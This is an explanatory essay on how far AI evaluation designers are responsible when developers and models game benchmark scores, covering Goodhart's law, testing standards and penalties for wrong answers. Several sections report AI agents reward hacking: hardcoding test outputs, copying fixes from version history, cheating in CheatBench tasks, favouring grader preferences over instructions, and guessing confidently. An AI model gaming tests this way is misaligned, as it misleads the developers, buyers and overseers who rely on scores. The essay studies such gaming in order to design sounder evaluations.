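# Responsibility of evaluation designers for the behaviours their metrics induce

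## What do evaluation designers make, and how do scores change behaviour?

An AI evaluation is a procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a score. Its designer chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and sets the terms on which others may use it. When people care about the score, the companies that build models work to raise it, and models increasingly do the same while they take the test. Some of this work makes a model better at what the designer wanted to measure, but some only raises the score. How far the designer is responsible for these empty gains is a question in AI governance, with roots in older disputes about school tests, police statistics and monetary targets.

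### Benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. According to NIST, the US standards institute, SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents (models that work in steps, with tools such as a command line) can fix bugs in real codebases. Its grader, the part that turns an answer into a score, is a program that runs automated tests on the repaired code. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score, with rules on who may submit and how often. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer.

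Developers use a reward model to score another model's answers during training. The reward model has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built to give its models a "Nerdy" persona. It scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. The trained models learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on those outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with an apparent fixation on goblins that nobody at OpenAI had wanted.

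The designer's choices that matter most here are the tasks, the scoring rule, who sees the test, and how often a developer may submit. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for benchmark builders, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside recommend enough tasks to detect a 1% improvement reliably (in practice a few thousand), a single headline number, and few or no later changes, so that scores stay comparable over time. This advice is meant to get researchers to adopt a benchmark, but a single number on a test that rarely changes is also a very convenient target to optimise for. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that researchers can exploit the peculiarities of any benchmark, and they recommend variety (many writers, many environments) to make that harder.

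Access to the tasks involves a similar trade-off. Publishing every task lets outsiders find mistakes in the test, but it also lets developers train on it. If the designer hides the answers but returns a score for each submission, each score still reveals a little about them, which is one reason to limit submissions.

### Three routes from score to behaviour

Suppose a university group releases a coding test called Mend, with 500 bugs from open-source programs. A model receives a program and a description of the fault, can run any command, and returns changed code. The grader runs ten automated checks for each bug, and the score is the share of bugs for which all ten pass. Everything is public, and anyone may run the test as often as they like.

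Developers will use Mend to choose between models. AI providers may run benchmarks regularly throughout development, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), and the results play a central role when companies release and market a model. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would fix half of all bugs like Mend's in the long run. On 500 bugs, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500)). If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 53.4% on average, and the developer will announce that version. This average gain of 3.4 points comes from selection alone, without cheating or any version learning from Mend. With 5,000 bugs, it would shrink to 1.1 points. The developer may also tune the model for Mend. If all 500 bugs are in Python,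 for example, the developer has a reason to spend the next month on Python.

A developer can also train a model on the score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose that in one attempt the model doesn't repair the fault, but writes code that recognises the inputs in Mend's ten checks and returns the expected outputs. All ten pass, and training strengthens that behaviour exactly as it would strengthen a real repair. Rogero calls this "almost tautologically true". Holding some checks back may help less than one would hope. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a programming environment in which agents could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. Held-out tests only minimally improved detection of this, while a language model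 acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

A model can also pursue the score during a run, with no change to its training. Mend's programs come with their version history, which contains the fixes human programmers made long ago, so a model with a command line can look them up. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents doing this. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved rather than derived 63% of its successful fixes on a related test, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor used an AI agent to classify the runs, so the figure depends on that agent's judgement.

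The behaviour extends well beyond coding. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents assignments in ten categories and, in most of them, planted a clue that led to the answers. In one assignment, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken and was told to aim for the highest score it could get in the round, while the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Because the agents were deliberately tempted, these rates would not carry over directly to ordinary work. A smaller result may matter more to designers. In an existing chess test, agents were told to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, asking instead for a demonstration of chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply.

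Training is connected to how strongly a model pursues a high score during a run. Rogero reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model strongly favoured the grader's preferences when they conflicted with human instructions. This tendency grew as training went on.

### Gaming and its neighbours

Several different things can push a score above what a model deserves, and they call for different remedies.

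| Term | Meaning | Example on Mend |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Raising a score without the matching gain in what the score should measure, whoever does it | A developer lets the model retry each bug until the public checks pass and reports a single attempt |
| Reward hacking | Gaming by the model itself, with only the access a normal run gives it | The model copies the fix from the version history |
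| Developer-assisted cheating | Gaming in which the developer gives the model answers or privileged information | The developer puts the 500 fixes into the model's instructions |
| Contamination | The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data | The training data includes web pages that discuss the bugs and their fixes |
| Ordinary overfitting | A fit to the particular items of a test that does not carry over to new ones | The developer keeps the luckiest of ten equally good versions |

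Contamination concerns training data and can happen by accident, since a developer who trains on a large part of the web may include Mend without knowing it. Overfitting can also result from honest selection, but it starts to become gaming when a developer produces fifty near-identical versions to get the best score. An exploit is narrower than any of these. It is a specific, repeatable way to raise a score without doing the task, such as the lookup in Mend's history. Exploits damage construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

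Usage in the field varies. NIST, for example, divides cheating into "grader gaming" and "solution contamination". It counts a model finding the answer during a run as solution contamination, which is reward hacking under the definitions above.

There is a deeper disagreement about what counts as cheating. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have understood an unstated one, because the score misleads either way. Phan and colleagues want to know about the model's propensity to cheat, so they require the assignment to make clear, in common-sense terms, that honest work is expected, and they do not penalise a model for exploring its workspace or coming across a clue. Each standard suits its purpose, but under NIST's, a model can cheat on a test whose designer never told anyone what was intended, and it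 is then much less obvious who is at fault.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, presented a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers. The reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, covers the troubled period after Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971. It includes the famous remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. The relationships then broke down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures they had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls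 the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it.

Goodhart's remark is about real regularities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that they depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected, and are not flukes. Goodhart did not suggest that anybody lies or that the measure was bad to begin with, and "tend to" leaves room for exceptions. In his later account, authorities who have set a target often want to show that people are meeting it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation. The designer of a popular benchmark could have the same motive.

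Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) credits Strathern, who was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, with a more succinct and more general version than Goodhart's. Her version is also much stronger, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to". Read literally, it is false of Mend, where the score is still a fairly good measure if a developer raises it by teaching a model to repair code.

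In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should be tracking. Goodhart's remark does not include this second effect. Campbell described the evidence as mostly anecdotal, and thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching. In one of his anecdotes, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, the contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to improve scores on that one test.

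These laws cover several mechanisms at once, and the mechanisms matter for blame. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The 3.4 points that the luckiest version gained on Mend are an example.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
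- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, breaks it. This is the closest to Campbell's law.

The regressional effect, they write, "cannot be avoided". A designer can shrink it with a larger test, and it would be odd to blame anyone for what remains. In the adversarial case, someone else exploits the metric, but the designer may have made that possible.

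### Who might share the responsibility

The designer of Mend chose to include the version history with the programs. The operator, whoever runs the test on a model, could have removed it. Operators' settings affect scores. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's scores dropped sharply. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks. The developer decides what to train on and which result to announce.

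The model's conduct plainly helps produce the score too, although whether a model can bear responsibility is a matter for moral argument. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. In its recorded reasoning, the model rejected the idea of looking at a colleague's submission, but its next command opened the file.

Finally, people publish scores and use them to decide what to buy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that benchmarks guide model selection, investment and deployment. Eriksson and colleagues add that regulators use them too, since the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They also observe that a community of researchers typically adopts a benchmark as its shared framework. The university group that wrote Mend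 may never have expected a government to rely on it.

When a developer or a model raises a score without doing the work, how much should the evaluation's designer have anticipated, how much should they have prevented, and what did they owe the people who relied on the score?

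## When is a designer responsible for what others do to score well?

Being responsible can mean deserving blame for what has happened or having a duty to see that something happens in future. A designer can have the duty without deserving blame.

### Blame and the duty to look ahead

Van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* that blame requires some control over what happened. Two milder kinds of responsibility for the past require less. You are accountable if you owe others an explanation of your part in an event, and a reasonable suspicion that you had control is enough to make you accountable. You are liable if you owe them repair or compensation, and some philosophers think you can be liable without being at fault. Someone who hits a stranger during a seizure owes an explanation and perhaps a call to the doctor, but nobody should blame them.

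If a user shows that models are copying Mend's fixes from the version history, the university group behind Mend owes an immediate explanation, and arguably a corrected test, even before anyone has decided whether the group was at fault.

The duty to look ahead is an obligation to "see to it" that some result holds. Van de Poel and Sand, following the philosopher Robert Goodin, say this involves satisfying yourself that some process will bring the result about, checking now and then that the process still works, and changing it when it doesn't. For Mend, the result might be that scores roughly track the ability to repair code. The process might be to run the test in a sealed environment, have a person read a sample of runs every few months, and make a new version of the test when the sample contains copied fixes.

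A person can meet this duty and still see harm follow. The director of a bus company must make sure that drivers are qualified and vehicles are inspected regularly. If the director does so and a storm then causes a crash, the director has still met the duty. But if the Mend group never looks at a single run, it has neglected its duty even if, by luck, no model ever cheats. Judging designers only by whether somebody eventually gamed their test would get both cases wrong.

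Van de Poel and Sand require only that a designer know one workable process and be able to supervise it so that it succeeds under normal circumstances, not that the designer be able to guarantee the result. In 2026, normal circumstances include agents that search their workspace for shortcuts, so a designer who plans only for honest agents has not planned for normal use.

### Four tests

The literature on responsibility suggests four tests for a designer's part in gaming:

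- **Contribution:** did the design help bring the behaviour about?
- **Foreseeability:** could the designer have expected behaviour of this kind at the time?
- **Prevention:** could the designer have stopped it, or much of it, at reasonable cost?
- **Role:** does the designer's position, or something the designer has promised or claimed, carry a duty to prevent it?

A designer is to blame for what others do to score well only if the designer contributed to the behaviour, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it. The designer's role affects how hard they should have looked for such behaviour and how much others can fairly expect them to spend on preventing it. Contribution, foreseeability, preventability and the demands of the role are all matters of degree.

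By the usual criterion, a person contributes to an outcome if it would not have happened without what they did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, qualifies this in two ways. A person who meets the criterion is one cause among many, and is not thereby responsible for the whole outcome. A person can also sometimes be responsible for an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose three popular coding tests all include their version histories, and training on any two is enough to teach a model to look there for fixes. Each group of designers can truthfully say that the model would have picked up the habit without them. If that excused one group, it would excuse all three. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case with the same structure, in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough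 to poison it. They are inclined to hold all three responsible, because for each person there is some scenario in which that person's dose makes the difference. They admit that this condition may be too weak.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is hard to say who caused "unreliable AI scores", but easier to say who left the history in Mend's folders.

Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent. An oil executive may have had no way of knowing that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure, but should still have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly are likely to compromise safety. For the executive to be responsible, only the kind of mistake has to be foreseeable. Likewise, the Mend group needed to notice that the answers were in the same folder as the questions, but did not need to guess which command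 a model would type. Thompson's standard of care rises with the importance of the outcome, so a test that governments use to approve models calls for a more thorough search for flaws than a classroom exercise.

Most theorists would object to blaming a designer who could not have known what others would do to score well, even if the blame made other designers more careful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly all writers on the knowledge condition hold that blame must fit something about the person or what they did, whatever good effects it might have. A forward-looking duty is a fairer way to get designers to take more care.

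Under a rough rule in American negligence law, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, people should take a precaution if its burden is less than the loss multiplied by the chance of that loss. Suppose deleting Mend's history takes two days, and leaving it in creates a one-in-ten chance that fifty teams will each waste a five-day week on a model that cannot repair code. The expected loss is 0.1 × 50 × 5 = 25 working days, so the group should delete the history. Writing another 4,500 bugs, at an hour each, would take more than 560 working days. That would usefully cut the gain from lucky selection by about two-thirds, but a small university group could reasonably decline. Some precautions also make a test worse. Blocking internet access, for example, prevents an agent from looking up documentation as a human programmer would.

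The role test is the least settled. Van de Poel and Sand think taking on a new responsibility is usually optional, and sometimes admirable, but can become obligatory. They mention how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire unusual abilities to deal with it, and how the person is connected to it. A causal connection without fault is probably not enough on its own. By these criteria, a developer that builds a reward model for its own products has a very strong duty, since it chose the score, trains on it and sells the result. A company that charges for a place on its leaderboard has a fairly strong duty. A doctoral student who posts a test online has a much weaker one, at least at the start.

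### The problem of many hands

The tests are easiest to apply when one person designed the evaluation, but often nobody can say who did. A student who has since left may have written Mend's checks. A professor approved the release, a volunteer packaged the code, an operator ran it with internet access, a developer trained on it, and a newspaper printed the ranking. If the ranking misleads a hospital choosing a coding tool, each can say that their part was small.

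Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 paper on government. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors later gave a stricter definition, quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews): the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible.

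In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. All four can arise in evaluation. For example, a designer may dismiss a broken grader as an ordinary bug, say that "the model hacked the test", and release the code under a licence that disclaims all warranty.

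In his 2017 chapter, Thompson argues that people could pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do, but that it has limits. Even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm may be far larger than the sum of the individual faults. He therefore proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility. An organisation investigates a failure, separates structural defects from personal errors, and appoints particular people to monitor the structure and recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame next time. He notes the irony that this remedy adds to the number of people involved.

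The people in charge should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because, as Thompson observes, knowledge of an organisation comes largely from working inside it. The person who best understands how models exploit a benchmark may well work for a developer that the benchmark ranks. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, worry that test makers and model makers could collude to create a test that suits a particular model.

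Thompson's method needs a record of who decided what, and benchmarks often lack one. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications critical of benchmarking, and report that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's dataset, when, and how. They cite a study in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. They also report that incentives differ. Academics may mainly want to develop methods, companies want commercial results, and regulators have a particular responsibility to consider practical use and later effects. As a result, the people who most need a test fixed are often not in the best position to fix it.

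Eriksson and colleagues want benchmarks to meet the same standards of transparency, fairness and explainability as the models they evaluate. They call for standard methods of judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy, and address most of their recommendations to policymakers. Their argument supports holding designers accountable in general, but does not settle how to divide the blame when a developer games a particular test. They found their sources by following citations from one well-known critique, so their review is better evidence of which faults occur than of how common they are.

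### What educational testing has worked out

Educational testers have long debated the duties of test makers. According to *Testing Standards*, from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the council and two other American associations, which represent educational researchers and psychologists, have published joint standards since 1966. Wohnig and colleagues think the AI field should learn from this tradition. They point out that AI evaluations have no proctors, identity checks or appeals, unlike high-stakes human exams such as the SAT, and ask why machines face a lower standard. One reason is money, since exam boards can charge fees and employ permanent staff, and the Mend group does neither.

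People in educational testing disagree about whether the consequences of using a test are part of its validity, a dispute that is especially relevant to designers. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Test makers and users should therefore appraise a test's actual and potential consequences. People often forget that Messick counted a bad consequence against validity only if it came from a flaw in the measurement, meaning that the test either omitted part of what it should measure or rewarded something else.

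When a firm buys a model with a high Mend score and finds that it can only copy fixes, this counts against Mend's validity, because the score rewarded copying. Mend also leads developers to neglect other programming languages in favour of Python. If Mend is presented only as a test of Python repair, its scores may still be accurate, and the neglect is a bad consequence of a valid test.

In 1997, Lorrie Shepard defended treating consequences as part of a test's validity. She argued that anyone who recommends a test for some purpose is claiming that its use will do good, so its side effects are evidence about that claim. On this view, the drift to Python matters if the group promoted Mend as a way to improve coding tools in general. In a reply the same year, W. James Popham agreed that people who make and use tests should study the consequences, but he rejected the concept of "consequential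 validity". He wanted to keep "validity" for the accuracy of conclusions drawn from scores, and thought that adding social effects would confuse people who needed a clear idea of it.

Michael Kane's argument-based approach avoids much of the quarrel over the word. Whoever proposes a use for a score writes out the steps from performance to decision, and then checks the doubtful ones. For Mend, they might be:

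1. If all ten checks pass, the model has fixed the bug.
2. The 500 bugs are a fair sample of bugs of their kind.
3. A model that fixes them will also fix new bugs in a firm's own code.
4. The firm should therefore buy the model with the highest score.

Different exploits break different steps. If a model hardcodes the expected outputs, step 1 fails. If it copies a fix from the version history, the program works, so step 1 holds, but step 3 fails because a firm's new bugs have no fix to copy. Improving the checks would not stop the copying. The steps also help determine responsibility, since a designer who asserts only the first two is less responsible when a firm relies on the fourth.

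The validity dispute therefore matters less for designers than one might expect. Popham would let the Mend group call its test valid while developers neglect other languages, but he would still want someone to look into the neglect. I think the real disagreement is about how to divide that work between a test's maker and its users.

The opening chapter of the 2014 edition of the joint standards, *Validity*, describes validation much as Kane does, as constructing and evaluating arguments for and against an intended interpretation of scores. AERA's briefing on the edition, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, lists among the changes a clearer role for consequences in evaluating the "theory of action" behind a test's use, meaning the account of how testing is supposed to help. The 2014 edition also divides responsibilities between test makers and users, as an earlier edition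 did. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) says that the earlier edition's chapters on test development dealt mainly with makers' responsibilities and its chapters on applications mainly with users'. The table gives some of the duties in the 2014 edition, using "designer" for what the standards call a test developer.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for Mend |
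|---|---|---|
| State what the scores mean, and for which uses and test-takers | Designer | The group says that Mend measures the repair of Python bugs in open-source programs |
| Caution users against common or likely interpretations that lack support | Designer | It warns firms not to treat the score as general programming ability |
| Give reasons and evidence for any indirect benefit of the testing itself | Whoever recommends the test on that ground | It explains why competition on Mend should lead to better coding tools |
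| Justify a new use that nobody has validated | User | A government that wants to approve models by their Mend scores does its own study |
| Investigate whether unintended consequences come from a flaw in the test | No single party | Someone checks whether high scores come from copied fixes |

The phrase "common or likely" amounts to a foreseeability test. A designer need not imagine every misuse, but cannot ignore one that everybody can foresee. The last duty is the most likely to be neglected when many people share responsibility, because no particular person has to carry it out.

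### The case against holding designers responsible

Opponents of designer responsibility can argue that nobody forced a developer to train on Mend's answers. When people act freely and knowingly, we normally blame them and not whoever gave them the opportunity. This argument is largely right about developer-assisted cheating. If a developer puts all 500 fixes into a model's instructions, the designer bears almost none of the blame, because few designs of a public test would have prevented it.

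The argument is weaker for reward hacking. When training strengthens whatever passes the ten checks, the designer wrote the rule that the training follows, and it is doubtful that the model chose freely in the sense the argument requires. The argument also treats blame as a fixed quantity, so that blaming the developer leaves none for the designer, but on Thompson's account both can be at fault for different things. Some distortions also involve no gaming. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. If the designers use only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero, although they are equally able.

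A second argument is that a public benchmark is a gift, often from academics whom nobody pays to maintain it. Eriksson and colleagues confirm that work on datasets has low status in machine learning. Van de Poel and Sand warn that new responsibilities can conflict with those a person already has, and a lecturer who spends every weekend patching Mend presumably has less time for other duties. These are good reasons not to demand years of free maintenance, but they don't excuse silence about a known flaw, since a warning takes an hour to write and the people who rely on the test may have no other way to find out. The gift is also not entirely selfless, because a widely used benchmark brings its authors citations and influence.

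Users also misread scores, however carefully designers explain them. The testing standards sensibly require users to justify the uses they invent, so a government that approves models by their Mend scores can't blame the university group that designed the test. But designers remain responsible for misreadings that they encourage. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier work by Raji and others, who call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark dataset as general purpose. If the Mend group had named its test "General Programming Intelligence", it would be responsible if buyers believed the name.

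The practical worry about broad liability is that small groups would stop releasing tests if every designer had to predict exploits, monitor submissions and compensate disappointed buyers. Companies with large legal teams would then write most of the tests. Nobody knows how many designers would give up, but the worry is reasonable and counts strongly against broad liability. It counts much less against duties that take little work, such as looking for obvious exploits before release and disclosing known ones. More demanding duties could wait until people rely on the test. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority became widely used, so requiring designers to maintain all of them permanently would mostly waste effort on tests that few people use.

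### Designers who want to steer a field

The gift argument is least convincing when the designer releases a metric in order to change what others work on. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend doing this in the Center for AI Safety guide, arguing that metrics drive machine learning and that anyone who wants to influence the field must therefore define metrics for the problems they care about. There is nothing wrong with this, and a good safety benchmark might draw hundreds of researchers to a neglected problem.

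Publishing a metric so that others will optimise it changes how a designer fares on the four tests. The designer has set out to contribute to their behaviour and should expect them to optimise the metric. The result of the role test also changes, because Van de Poel and Sand compare taking on a responsibility to making a promise, and a designer who tells a field that higher scores mean progress has come close to promising that they do. The testing standards support the same conclusion, since they require evidence from anyone who recommends a test for its indirect benefits.

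Hendrycks and Woodside accept part of this. They think designers must "maintain the area" after release to make sure researchers are doing things correctly. Peer reviewers may notice when a method exploits a quirk of the benchmark, but sometimes they don't know enough to spot it. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advise designers to produce high-quality research on the benchmark themselves. Once models have solved it, new benchmarks are needed to expose what it missed. This duty is forward-looking, but it suits a field in which researchers publish their methods. If a company announces a score without explaining how it got there, reviewers have very little to check.

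Designers who want influence usually show it by offering prizes, opening a public leaderboard, or asking developers to report the score with every new model. Those actions create the extra duty whether or not the designer admits to the aim, so a designer who hides it usually owes no less than one who is honest about it.

Some designers acquire their influence by accident. Eriksson and colleagues describe how researchers introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, the model becomes popular, and the benchmark becomes a standard that its makers neither intended nor expected. These designers made no promise to anyone, but they may be the only people who can change the official grader, and the stakes rise as more people rely on it. Van de Poel and Sand count both among the considerations that can make a responsibility obligatory. The responsibility need not be permanent. The designers could repair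 the test, hand it to someone with the time to do so, or announce that they no longer maintain it and that nobody should trust new scores.

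## Can gaming be predicted before an evaluation is released?

Thompson's standard of care requires a designer to foresee kinds of behaviour. Some kinds, of which guessing is the simplest, follow so directly from a scoring rule that anyone can work them out on paper.

### Guessing and the price of a wrong answer

Suppose a quiz awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and declining earns none, so answering is the better strategy even when p is 1%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for every grader that marks answers only as right or wrong, and call the proof trivial.

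A penalty for wrong answers lets the designer choose how confident a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, the average score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. Answering at 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline, while answering at 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

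Kalai and Nachum, who work at OpenAI, argue in their paper that the usual way of grading helps "hallucinations" (plausible, confident falsehoods) persist. Of the ten benchmarks they examined from influential leaderboards, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chat replies on a ten-point scale. Its rubric could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer containing factual errors a 5 or 6. SWE-bench was among the nine, so a coding agent that submits a broken repair scores the same as one that admits it couldn't find the fault.

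The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below apply penalties to the paper's figures.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
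| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave wrong answers to more than three-quarters of the questions. With either penalty, GPT-5-mini scores much higher than o4-mini, and a model that declined every question would have scored higher than both. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't seem to come from a lack of knowledge, because when both models were instructed always to guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

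Benchmark designers had plenty of warning that scoring only accuracy encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that the SAT used to penalise wrong answers and that Indian entrance exams have done so too. Engineers had also worked out by 1970 when a recognition system should decline to answer. In the designers' defence, a test of how much a model knows may reasonably encourage guesses, but problems arise when developers and buyers treat accuracy as a measure of reliability.

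### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues want designers of existing benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. They argue that a new hallucination test would have little influence while many established tests reward guessing. They want the penalty stated because the right one depends on the use. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is unstated, a low one favours models that guess more and a high one favours models that abstain more, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair.

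The 2026 version calls such questions "open rubrics" and tests them on four frontier models from different companies. The experiment adds a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When scoring included a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, with Gemini rising from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore drop a safeguard that improves the penalised score. The safeguard also raised all four models' scores when the penalty was applied but not stated (Gemini rose from 0.43 to 0.52), so most of the incentive seems to come from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. Stating the penalty also lets the same model guess freely on tests that ask for guesses.

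Some newer tests have adopted penalties for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge that cites Kalai and colleagues, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which makes 50% the break-even confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a company's documents, and applies a penalty of 4, which raises the break-even to 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. The older, established tests, which Kalai and colleagues most wanted to change, have changed much less. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), four benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, including MMLU and GSM8K, still give no credit for declining to answer.

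*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) questions whether a better scoring rule would help, arguing that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models. It says a model can't detect that it lacks grounds for an answer, so a benchmark that rewards declining can only teach it to produce the words "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training data. The SimpleQA figures count against the strong form of this claim. When allowed to decline, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told always to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy on the whole test rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it would have declined, so it had some idea of which ones it didn't know. Training can also build on this ability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility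 Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested stated thresholds on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. The four frontier models in the OpenAI experiment did decline more often as the threshold rose, so Moon's finding may not carry over to larger models. Designers can still use the arithmetic to identify the behaviour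 that selection and training will favour, but Moon's result shows that they can't use it to predict how a particular model will behave when it is first given the rule.

### Work that no score records

Developers also have to divide their time between what a test measures and what it leaves out. Economists have studied the same choice in employment, where an employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent") whose effort it can't observe directly. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They argued that most jobs include several tasks, and that a bonus for the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others, so the employer may lose more than it gains.

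Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a coding model. It can make the model's repairs correct more often, which Mend measures, or make the repaired code easier for people to read, which Mend doesn't measure. The benefit to users from each kind of work equals the square root of the weeks spent on it, so early weeks help most. Five weeks on each gives users 2√5, or about 4.5 units of benefit. If the developer cares only about its place on the leaderboard, it spends all ten weeks on correctness and users get √10, or about 3.2. Nobody has gamed anything, and Mend's score is perfectly accurate. A more precise version of Mend wouldn't help, and could make things worse if it led developers to care more about the score.

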